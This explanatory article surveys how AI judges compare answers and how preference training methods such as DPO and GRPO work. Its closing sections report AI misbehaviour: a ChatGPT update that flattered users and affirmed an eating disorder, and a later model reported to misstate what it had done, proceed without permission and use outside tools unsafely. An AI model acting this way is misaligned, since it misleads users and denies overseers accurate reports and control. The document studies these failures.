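A simple model of a judge can explain both results. Suppose models A and B answer the same questions, with accuracies p_A and p_B. When only one answer is right, the judge picks it with probability q. When both are right or both are wrong, the judge picks at random. If A alone is right on a share x of the questions and B alone on a share y, then

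A's win rate = qx + (1 − q)y + (1 − x − y)/2 = 1/2 + (q − 1/2)(x − y)

Questions that both models get right add equally to both accuracies, so x − y equals p_A − p_B. Therefore

A's win rate = 1/2 + (q − 1/2)(p_A − p_B)

If q is 0.8, a model with 90% accuracy beats one with 80% accuracy in 53% of comparisons, and a model with 15% accuracy beats one with 5% equally often. The more accurate model wins more than half of comparisons as long as the judge does better than chance, but for a given q, the win rate depends only on the difference between the accuracies.

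Using a weaker judge mainly means collecting more comparisons. With q at 0.6, the same ten-point lead produces a win rate of only 51%. It would take about 10,000 comparisons for a 51% win rate to be two standard errors above 50%, compared with about 1,100 for 53%.

Bias is harder to overcome, because more comparisons only measure the biased result more precisely. Suppose 60% of the pairs are both right or both wrong, and the judge picks B in 55% of those because B's answers look neater. This lowers A's win rate by 3 percentage points, which cancels the 3 points that A's ten-point lead in accuracy adds when q is 0.8. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed their rankings. In their data, correctness mattered much more than these features, and the main tie-breaker they identified also favoured the more accurate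 models.

A single vote between two medical answers combines several qualities that matter, and it counts a disastrous answer as an ordinary loss. Suppose model A's answers deserve a rating of +2 in 70 of 100 cases and −2 in the other 30, while model B's always deserve +1. A wins 70% of the comparisons, but its average rating is 0.8 against B's 1.0, and it fails in 30% of cases.

*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) found that average scores gave more reliable overall rankings but could underrate strong models that made rare, serious errors. Comparisons were good at finding strong models among those with low averages. This favors comparisons when the models write advertising slogans, since a person can throw away a bad one, but for medical advice the rare errors may matter more than everything else.

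### Polished answers and plain ones

The calculation above treats the judge's reliability as fixed, but it depends partly on whether the judge sees one answer or two. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the style of answers. The study used pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. A language model was told to make the losing answer sound more confident, wordier or more flattering without changing any of its facts or errors. Four open models then judged the pairs again, once by comparing the answers and once by scoring each answer alone from 1 to 7.

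Rewriting the answers reversed about 35% of the judges' preferences when they compared answers, but only 9% when they scored them. Judges with about 70 billion parameters reversed their preferences roughly as often as those with 3 billion. In another test, the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. All three models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores.

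Scoring might look stable only because the judge misses small differences. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would be perfectly consistent. Tripathi and colleagues had judges evaluate pairs of answers that followed all the formatting rules in a prompt, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When comparing the two, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although a tie was the right verdict.

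A further experiment suggests that the scores were sensitive enough to be useful. In each pair, one answer followed every rule, and the other broke at least one but sounded confident. The confident tone barely affected how well the scoring judges identified the better answer, but it made the comparing judges much worse, especially when the weaker answer broke only one or two rules. Such rules are easy to check one answer at a time, so the result may not carry over to qualities such as wit, for which nobody can write a checklist.

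Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *The Comparative Trap* that whether comparing or grading works better depends on the answers. They measured how often judges agreed with people on ordinary answers from MT-Bench and on 319 deceptive pairs, in which one answer followed the instruction and the other looked better but failed to follow it.

| Judge | Ordinary answers, comparing | Ordinary answers, grading alone | Deceptive answers, comparing | Deceptive answers, grading alone |
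|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 52% | 36% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 62% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 55% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 52% | 86% | 88% |

These four judges agreed with people more often when comparing ordinary answers than when grading them, but grading worked better for deceptive answers. The small model Llama 3.1 8B did better by grading on both sets. GPT-3.5 Turbo's comparisons of the deceptive pairs were less accurate than chance. For GPT-4o, the strongest of these judges, the gap between the two methods on deceptive answers was only two points. Today's models are far stronger, so deceptive answers may now mislead them less often when they compare.

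Jeong and colleagues read the explanations that the judges gave for 100 mistaken comparisons and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the worse answer. In one case, the instruction asked for a witty headline about a study linking spinach to intelligence. The judge wrote that one headline might exaggerate, but chose it because it was more engaging.

Jeong and colleagues therefore had the judge critique each answer separately before comparing the two. On deceptive pairs, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 49% to 71%, but raised GPT-4o's by less than half a percentage point. Results on ordinary answers were close to those from plain comparison. The separate critiques take extra computation, but a judge can reuse them when the same answer appears in another pair.

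People's judgments also depend on whether they score answers or compare them, and not always in the same direction as those of AI judges. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2024), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found cases in which human annotators gave higher ratings to denser answers but preferred the more accurate ones when comparing. In the same study, models trained on rankings beat models trained on ratings when evaluators compared answers, but not when they scored them.

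### Circles and close calls

AI judges also sometimes prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) says earlier research found that such cycles are common and that weaker judges produce more of them. In Xu, Ruis and colleagues' *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent preferences in 4% to 8% of cases, most often when the three models being compared were similar in quality. The rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo was 21% to 23% even when the models differed widely in quality.

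Most of these circles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over many questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, they found none among the overall win rates of 20 models. The ranking still depended on which model served as the fixed comparator. Comparing every model with every other and combining the results with a Bradley-Terry fit raised the rank correlation with Arena's ratings from 0.950 to 0.964.

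Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, argue that low average rates of circular preferences hide a serious problem. They had four LLM judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed circles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But across the four qualities tested, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one circle, depending on the judge and the quality. This is less alarming than it sounds, because eight summaries form 56 triples, so a rate of 2% would produce about one circle per document on average. Removing the circles with a special ranking method did not consistently bring the judges' rankings closer to people's.

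In the same study, Gupta and Kumar calculated a range for each score from 1 to 5 that a judge gave, which would contain the human grade at least 90% of the time. For fluency, the range covered nearly the entire scale, so a score of 4 was almost useless for predicting the human grade. For relevance, it covered about three of the five grades. Some of this could be due to poor calibration, since a judge that was always two points too strict would also get a wide range, and adding two points to its scores would fix the problem.

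*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains why a ranking can be accurate even when the judge is inconsistent. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two texts' scores, Δ, is the log-odds that the higher-scoring text wins. When the texts are nearly equal, Δ is close to zero and a reversed verdict hardly changes the fit, but when they are very different, a reversal is strong evidence of a mistake and can distort the ranking.

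They tested this on 200 school texts that teachers had already compared for readability. When the two texts in a pair swapped places, the small model Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. The two models' rankings were still almost equally close to the teachers', with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69, because Gemma's inconsistency was worst on texts of similar difficulty. Across six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on very different pairs predicted ranking quality well, but consistency on similar pairs did not.

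Close calls affect a ranking more when all the models in it are similar in quality. Remeli and Hardt had removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. Putting them back on the mathematics benchmark made the ranking only slightly worse. But that group still ranged from weak models to strong ones, whereas only 15 points separated the top ten models on Arena in September 2026. Comparisons are good at separating strong models from weak ones, but a buyer choosing between the top two has much less reason to trust them.

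### Comparing translations and marking their errors

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) traces several changes in how WMT, a yearly machine translation contest, has judged translations. In 2006 judges graded translations on five-point scales. The next year, the organisers switched to ranking several translations of the same text, because judges agreed more that way. In 2016 they adopted direct scoring from 0 to 100, which needed at least 15 judgments per item to be reliable. As the programs improved, excellent human translations began to score below machine ones under this method. In 2021 the organisers introduced expert error marking, in which a translator highlights each mistake and records its type and severity.

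Error marking is an absolute standard, and Song and colleagues tested whether seeing two translations together would help people apply it. Professional translators judged Chinese-to-English and English-to-German entries from the 2023 contest. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or only chose the better of two.

Translators marked errors much more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When two translations of a Chinese text contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw them separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Consistency also improved by about 19 points between translations that the translators had not seen together, which suggests that comparing sharpened their general sense of what counts as an error. Some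 of the gain may have come from practice, because the same people had marked the single translations a year earlier.

The translators also marked a larger number of serious errors when they worked side by side on two translations. In the Chinese texts, they marked 3,027 major accuracy errors this way, compared with 2,120 when they worked on one translation at a time. Some of the additional errors had been moved from another category, but many were new. Still, a system's score did not seem to depend much on which system it was paired with. One system that appeared in two German pairs scored −0.29 in one and −0.31 in the other, on a scale where lower is better.

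Marking errors in two translations side by side took about 20% longer than marking one translation at a time, while choosing the better translation took about 60% less time. All three methods gave the same winner in every Chinese pair. Their results differed for one German pair, where the choices showed no significant difference. Choosing therefore saves time for anyone who needs only a ranking. But if both translations turn "million" into "billion", the error doesn't affect the choice, while error marking counts it against both.

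Agreement between translators was low throughout. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for German when they marked errors in two translations side by side, but only to 0.24 when they only chose the better one. For Chinese, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.25. The benefit for German seems to have come from combining the comparison with the fixed list of errors.

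### Grading paintings

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain from comparing when the question was about beauty, for which no list of errors exists. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts per category (landscapes, figures, and flowers and birds). They rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including brush technique and composition. They also compared pairs of the same paintings, making 45,900 judgments in total.

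Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured how well the rankings agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical orders. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Each expert had made many more comparisons than ratings, but the gap remained when the researchers equalised the numbers.

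They then used the ratings to give the comparisons a fixed scale. Paintings on whose ratings the experts closely agreed served as anchors. If a painting's score from the comparisons is s, its final grade is

grade = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(m·s + k)))

The researchers chose m and k so that the anchor paintings' grades were close to their average ratings. The formula always gives a grade between 1 and 5 and, if m is positive, keeps the paintings in the order the comparisons produced.

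Zhao and colleagues calculated the grades with two ranking methods. The two sets of grades differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them. The ratings were the only link between the categories, since no expert compared a landscape with a figure painting.

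## Training language models on pairs of answers

The experts who judged Chinese paintings both compared and rated them, so the researchers could turn a ranking into grades. Developers who train language models on preference pairs often have only comparisons.

### What a reward model's score leaves out

A developer trains a reward model by minimising a *loss*, a number that is high when the model fits the data badly. For one preference pair, the loss is

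loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry curve. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

As with chess ratings, adding a constant to both scores does not change the loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. A reward model might give two poems scores of 5 and 3, and two answers to a tax question scores of −1 and −3. The loss is 0.13 for each pair, and both poems could be dreadful and both tax answers correct, even though the poems scored higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers have commonly shifted the scores to average zero. A score of zero then represents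 a typical answer in the data, which may or may not be acceptable.

The lack of a fixed zero in the scores does no harm in training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same best model, because the model has to answer every prompt and the scores only affect which answer it gives. The missing zero matters when somebody compares the score with a pass mark, for instance to decide whether a chatbot should send its answer or refer the question to a person.

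Reinforcement learning on these scores does have one fixed reference point. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the *reference model*, and subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the copy's. A number called β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty limits how far the model can change, but a model that stays close to a bad reference model will also be bad.

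### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model. Their method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), starts from a formula for the best possible model under the penalty. That model gives an answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out when we subtract one score from the other, and the loss becomes

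loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

With direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer can train the language model directly on the pairs. In the original experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at controlling the sentiment of a text, summarising and answering single questions.

Only the gap between the two logarithms affects the loss. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer 20% of the time, the rejected answer 10% of the time and some other answer 70% of the time. With β at 0.1, training could end in either of these ways:

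| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.693 |
| First outcome | 40% | 4% | 56% | 0.616 |
| Second outcome | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.616 |

In the first outcome, training doubles the chosen answer's probability and multiplies the rejected answer's by 0.4. In the second, it multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.1. The chosen answer's factor is five times the rejected answer's in both cases, so the losses are equal, even though in the second outcome the model gives the chosen answer half as often as before training.

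The combined probability of the two answers has fallen by 19 percentage points. That probability must go to other answers, and the pair contains no information about them. If it goes to rewordings of the chosen answer, the shift does no harm, but it could also go to answers worse than the rejected one.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the probability of preferred answers *likelihood displacement*. They produced it using one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

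This can happen because of how a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and has another list, W, for each word in its vocabulary. The better a word's W lines up with h, the more probable the word. To widen the gap between the two answers, training moves h in the direction W(chosen) − W(rejected), and any other word whose W points that way becomes more likely too.

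Suppose each list had only one number, measuring agreement: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Then W("No") − W("Never") is +1, which is in the same direction as W("Yes"). If h starts at 0, each word has a probability of one third. Moving h to 1 raises "Yes" to 84% and lowers "No" to 11% and "Never" to 4%. As intended, "No" is now 2.7 times as likely as "Never", but the model usually says "Yes".

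For longer answers, the effect also depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from these representations and trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The more similar the answers were, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, while for the least similar pairs it rose. Differences in wording between the two answers did not predict the effect.

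Displacement made two chat models less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even though the researchers were training them to refuse. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between answers with the same label. The chat models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". On the requests used in training, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests that the models had not seen.

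The loss went down as intended, so developers would have to count refusals to notice the problem. Razin and colleagues prevented it by training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, which raised refusal rates. Adding a loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved chat models in general use, so displacement may often be harmless there.

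According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more often than the current model implies, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. *ACPO* (2026) found displacement in models that handle images as well as text. Under DPO, the chosen answers' probability rose briefly and then declined, so the paper proposes putting most of the training pressure on the rejected answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for losses that don't drive both probabilities towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

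### Grading on a curve within a group

Developers often train reasoning models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which doesn't need preference pairs. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, typically 4 to 16, and a judge or a program gives each one a reward. GRPO then calculates an *advantage* for each answer, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

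Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A judge might mark answers out of 10, where anything below 6 is unacceptable, while a right-or-wrong check gives 1 or 0.

| Scorer | Rewards of four answers | Average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, all answers bad | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| Judge, all answers good | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
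| Check, all answers wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Check, one answer right | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

GRPO reinforces the bad answer that scored 3 exactly as strongly as the good answer that scored 9. Subtracting the average reward removes information about how high the rewards are, and dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart they are. Rewards of 2.9, 3, 3 and 3.1 would also produce the same advantages.

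GRPO scores each answer relative to the group's average, but with the right-or-wrong check it never reinforces a wrong answer, even the least bad one in the group. A wrong answer gets 0, which can't be above the average of a set of zeros and ones. When all four answers are wrong, the group has no effect on training.

The check itself has to be right. *TRUER* (2026) considers training in which nobody knows the correct answers, so the program rewards whichever answer is most common. If 18 of 32 attempts share the same wrong answer and 10 are correct, each of those 18 gets an advantage of +0.88 and each correct one gets −1.13. Training then makes the shared mistake more common.

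Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *CoRPO* that GRPO can reinforce failures. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to judge which of two solutions was correct. In one attempt at a programming question, the model favoured the wrong solution and got a reward of −1. Other attempts did worse, so the group's average was −1.125. The advantage was therefore +0.125 before division by the standard deviation, and training made the wrong verdict more likely. In one batch from early in training, 18% of all attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

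To prevent this, Garg and colleagues set a threshold, the lowest reward that counts as correct, and subtract the higher of the threshold and the group's average from each answer's reward. With a threshold of 0, the wrong verdict gets an advantage of −1. When the group's average is above the threshold, answers are still compared with that average, so training continues to favor the better ones. After training on programming problems, the new method scored higher than GRPO on mathematics (61.7% against 60.2%) but lower on programming (65.5% against 67.1%). After training on mathematics, it was about equal on programming and 1.5 points lower on mathematics.

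There is also a good argument that reinforcing the least bad answer matters less than it seems. Subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged over many groups, because one answer can only gain probability if others lose it. If a model only writes answers worth 1, 2 or 3, comparing them with a fixed standard of 6 would push all of them down, but it would push the 3s down least, so over many groups they would still gain on the others.

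Replacing the average with a fixed baseline has not shown a clear benefit in experiments. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tried baselines of 0 and 1 on science questions, and both worked about as well as the average. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) found that a fixed baseline of 0.5 made GRPO less stable and significantly less accurate.

A weak model may have to learn to write answers that score 3 before it can write one that scores 8. Rewarding an answer that scores 3 makes sense if it is a step towards a good answer, but does harm if the judge's scores for bad answers are mostly noise.

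### Putting the level back

Researchers have tried to repair these methods in several ways, but some of the repairs restore the probability of an answer and others restore information about its quality. *Cal-DPO*, by Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), belongs with the first. It adds two terms to a DPO-style loss:

(log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − 1/(2β))² + (log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) + 1/(2β))²

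The added terms give each answer its own target. With β at 0.1, the chosen answer's logarithm should rise to +5 and the rejected answer's should fall to −5. A logarithm of +5 means the answer has become about 148 times as likely, which is possible for long answers because any exact wording starts out extremely improbable. For the two outcomes in the DPO table, the added terms come to 35.2 and 39.7, so the loss is now lower for the outcome in which the chosen answer became more likely. But every chosen answer gets the same target, even when it is only the better of two bad ones.

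Xiao and colleagues report that Cal-DPO did better than DPO on reasoning tests, and that the chosen answers' probability rose during training. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's. DPO raised their Llama-3-8B model's length-adjusted win rate from 3.7% to 9.4%, while Cal-DPO raised it only to 4.6%. Filtering out similar pairs by Razin and colleagues' score gave 6.2% or 8.1%, depending on how many pairs remained. Pang and colleagues' own method, which uses DPO for clear-cut pairs and trains the model to imitate the chosen answer in close ones, reached 14.4%. They may not have tuned the rival methods as carefully as their own.

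*Noise-contrastive alignment* (NCA) also gives each answer its own target. Its loss is based on classifying a single answer as more likely to have come from an ideal model or from the reference model, rather than on choosing the better of two answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, tested NCA on eight sets of reasoning, programming and mathematics problems. A large Mixtral model averaged 56.3% before either method was applied, 50.1% after DPO and 57.9% after NCA. A smaller model averaged 24.5% before, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA.

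These gains are on tests with fixed answers, where the chosen answer is often the correct solution and lowering its probability hurts performance. Chen and colleagues describe NCA as optimising absolute values, by which they mean probabilities. When the training data include ratings, NCA turns them into weights that add up to 1 for each prompt, so ratings of 1, 2, 2 and 3 have the same effect as 7, 8, 8 and 9.

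KTO, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, can restore information about quality because it trains on single answers labelled good or bad. It raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones, relative to the reference model and to how far the trained model has already moved from it. People can label two answers to the same prompt as bad, which a preference pair doesn't allow. But experimenters often create the labels from existing pairs by calling every chosen answer good and every rejected answer bad, in which case "good" only means "better than the other answer".

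Pang and colleagues compared KTO and DPO models trained on such pairs. Besides the win rates, they report average scores on six fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4-Turbo | Average on fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 3.7% | 58.4% |
| with DPO | 9.4% | 62.1% |
| with KTO | 4.3% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B, before | 2.4% | 55.8% |
| with DPO | 5.1% | 56.8% |
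| with KTO | 5.0% | 59.7% |

KTO did no better than DPO in the comparisons, but it scored higher on the fixed tests, especially with Mistral. On school mathematics problems, the Mistral model's score fell from 38.5% to 30.5% after training with DPO, but was 39.0% after training with KTO.

*Safe RLHF*, a 2023 method by Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University, goes furthest in restoring an absolute standard. People say which of two answers is more harmful, and also label each answer as harmful or harmless. A *cost model* C learns from both kinds of label:

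loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ × C(less harmful))

Here s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual comparison, and the other two set the zero point of the cost scale. If two harmful answers have costs of 5 and 3, subtracting 6 from each would leave the first term unchanged but raise the sum of the other two from 0.06 to 4.36, because harmful answers would then have negative costs. A positive cost therefore means "harmful" and a negative cost means "harmless", to the extent that the model has learned the labels.

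Training then maximises a separate helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%. A limit on the average still allows some harmful answers if the others are safe enough. The helpfulness reward comes from ordinary preference pairs, so it has no boundary between helpful and unhelpful answers.

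### Does it matter how good the pairs are?

Models may learn just as well from pairs of mediocre answers, which would make all these repairs less important. The best evidence for this is in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, averaged 57.2% on 11 tests. Its developers' recipe, DPO on answers that strong models wrote and GPT-4o graded, raised the average to 63.0%. Geng and colleagues instead took every chosen answer from a 3-billion-parameter model about as good as the starting model, and every rejected answer from a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their version averaged 63.4%.

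Imitating weak answers usually makes a model worse. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 63.9% to 56.1% when it imitated the chosen answers from a set of weak pairs, but rose to 64.5% when it was trained on the same pairs with DPO. DPO can help because the difference between a weak model's answers and a weaker model's can show how to improve, even if both models are often wrong. By the same reasoning, a fault that both models share would cancel out, and the model being trained would learn nothing about it.

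Training on the difference between two answers also doesn't show the model how far to go in the preferred direction. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama model, which wrote about 6 bold section headings per answer, to prefer answers with 3 headings to answers with 2. It then averaged 81 headings per answer, turning nearly every word into one. When they instead trained the model to imitate the answers with 3 headings, it averaged 4.4.

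Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tülu model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scored the answers with a reward model, then varied the quality of the chosen answers while keeping the gap between chosen and rejected answers roughly constant. Improving the chosen answers raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers the same raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

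The two studies disagree less than this suggests. On Pan and colleagues' three fixed tests, improving the chosen answers added between 0.7 and 3.1 points, much less than it added to the win rate. Geng and colleagues also found that quality mattered up to a point. Chosen answers from a model much weaker than the student helped less, and the benefit levelled off once they were about as good as the student's own. When both answers were very good, with the chosen ones from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model with 32 or 14 billion, training made the student worse. The student had become less likely to produce either answer, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid good answers.

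Pang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of quality in a small experiment in 2026. They selected 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same high score and 2,000 in which both had the same low score, and trained two models on each set with DPO. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, were:

| Model | Before training | After high-quality pairs | After low-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
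| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

They concluded that quality has a slight positive effect, much weaker than the effect of the difference in scores. The data hardly support even the slight effect, since Llama did marginally better with the low-quality pairs. Without the length adjustment, Mistral won 2.4% of comparisons after training on the high-quality pairs and 1.9% after training on the low-quality ones, a difference of about four questions out of 805, which could easily be due to chance.

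Both answers in each pair had the same score, so the one labelled "chosen" was no better by that measure. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so this design removed most of what it could have learned from either set. The result suggests that good answers are of little use to DPO when both answers in a pair are equally good. It can't show whether DPO learns more from good pairs than from bad ones when one answer is better than the other, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

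## Choosing whatever an audience prefers: a ChatGPT update and a simulated market

The people who label preference pairs usually follow a developer's instructions. Developers can also let an audience decide which outputs are better, for instance by training a chatbot on its users' reactions or an advertising model on what customers buy. These users and customers often can't tell whether an output they like is also true or good for them.

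### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT's affirmations included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

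OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

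A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up this way. Suppose

total reward = primary score + w × user approval

and a frank answer has a primary score of 5 and an approval score of 3, while a flattering one has 4 and 6. If w is 0.2, the frank answer wins by 5.6 to 5.2. A change that raises w to 0.3 leaves it ahead, by 5.9 to 5.8. A second change of the same size brings w to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 6.4 to 6.2. Anyone who tested either change alone would have seen the frank answer win.

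A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it isn't strictly a relative signal. It resembles the good-or-bad labels that KTO uses, except that each user applies their own criterion. OpenAI made the comparison afterwards, by giving the new version to a small number of users and checking whether they liked it better than the old one. Such *A/B tests* draw on thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use each version.

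The update did well in the A/B tests and in most of OpenAI's fixed tests, which cover mathematics, programming, chat and personality. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against a few testers' unease and decided to release the model.

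The old version of GPT-4o gave OpenAI a fixed anchor for comparison, but only for user approval. Even if users had preferred the new version by a wide margin, that result would not have shown whether it was honest. A written standard for honesty also existed, but nobody was measuring the model against it.

Users preferred the update in the A/B test but complained about it within days. An A/B test averages over many people and short periods, so it can miss compliments that become tiresome with repetition and harm to the few users for whom agreement is dangerous. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help with tiresome compliments, but less with a user who keeps enjoying a chatbot that confirms every suspicion. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at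 the time, so a problem affecting one in a thousand would have reached half a million people.

To reduce the flattery quickly, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, so its explanation of the cause is plausible but unproven.

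### What OpenAI changed, and a model it held back

Before April 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. After withdrawing the update, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measurement or an expert's impression. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers.

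In September 2026 OpenAI did block a release over behaviour. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article, that it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

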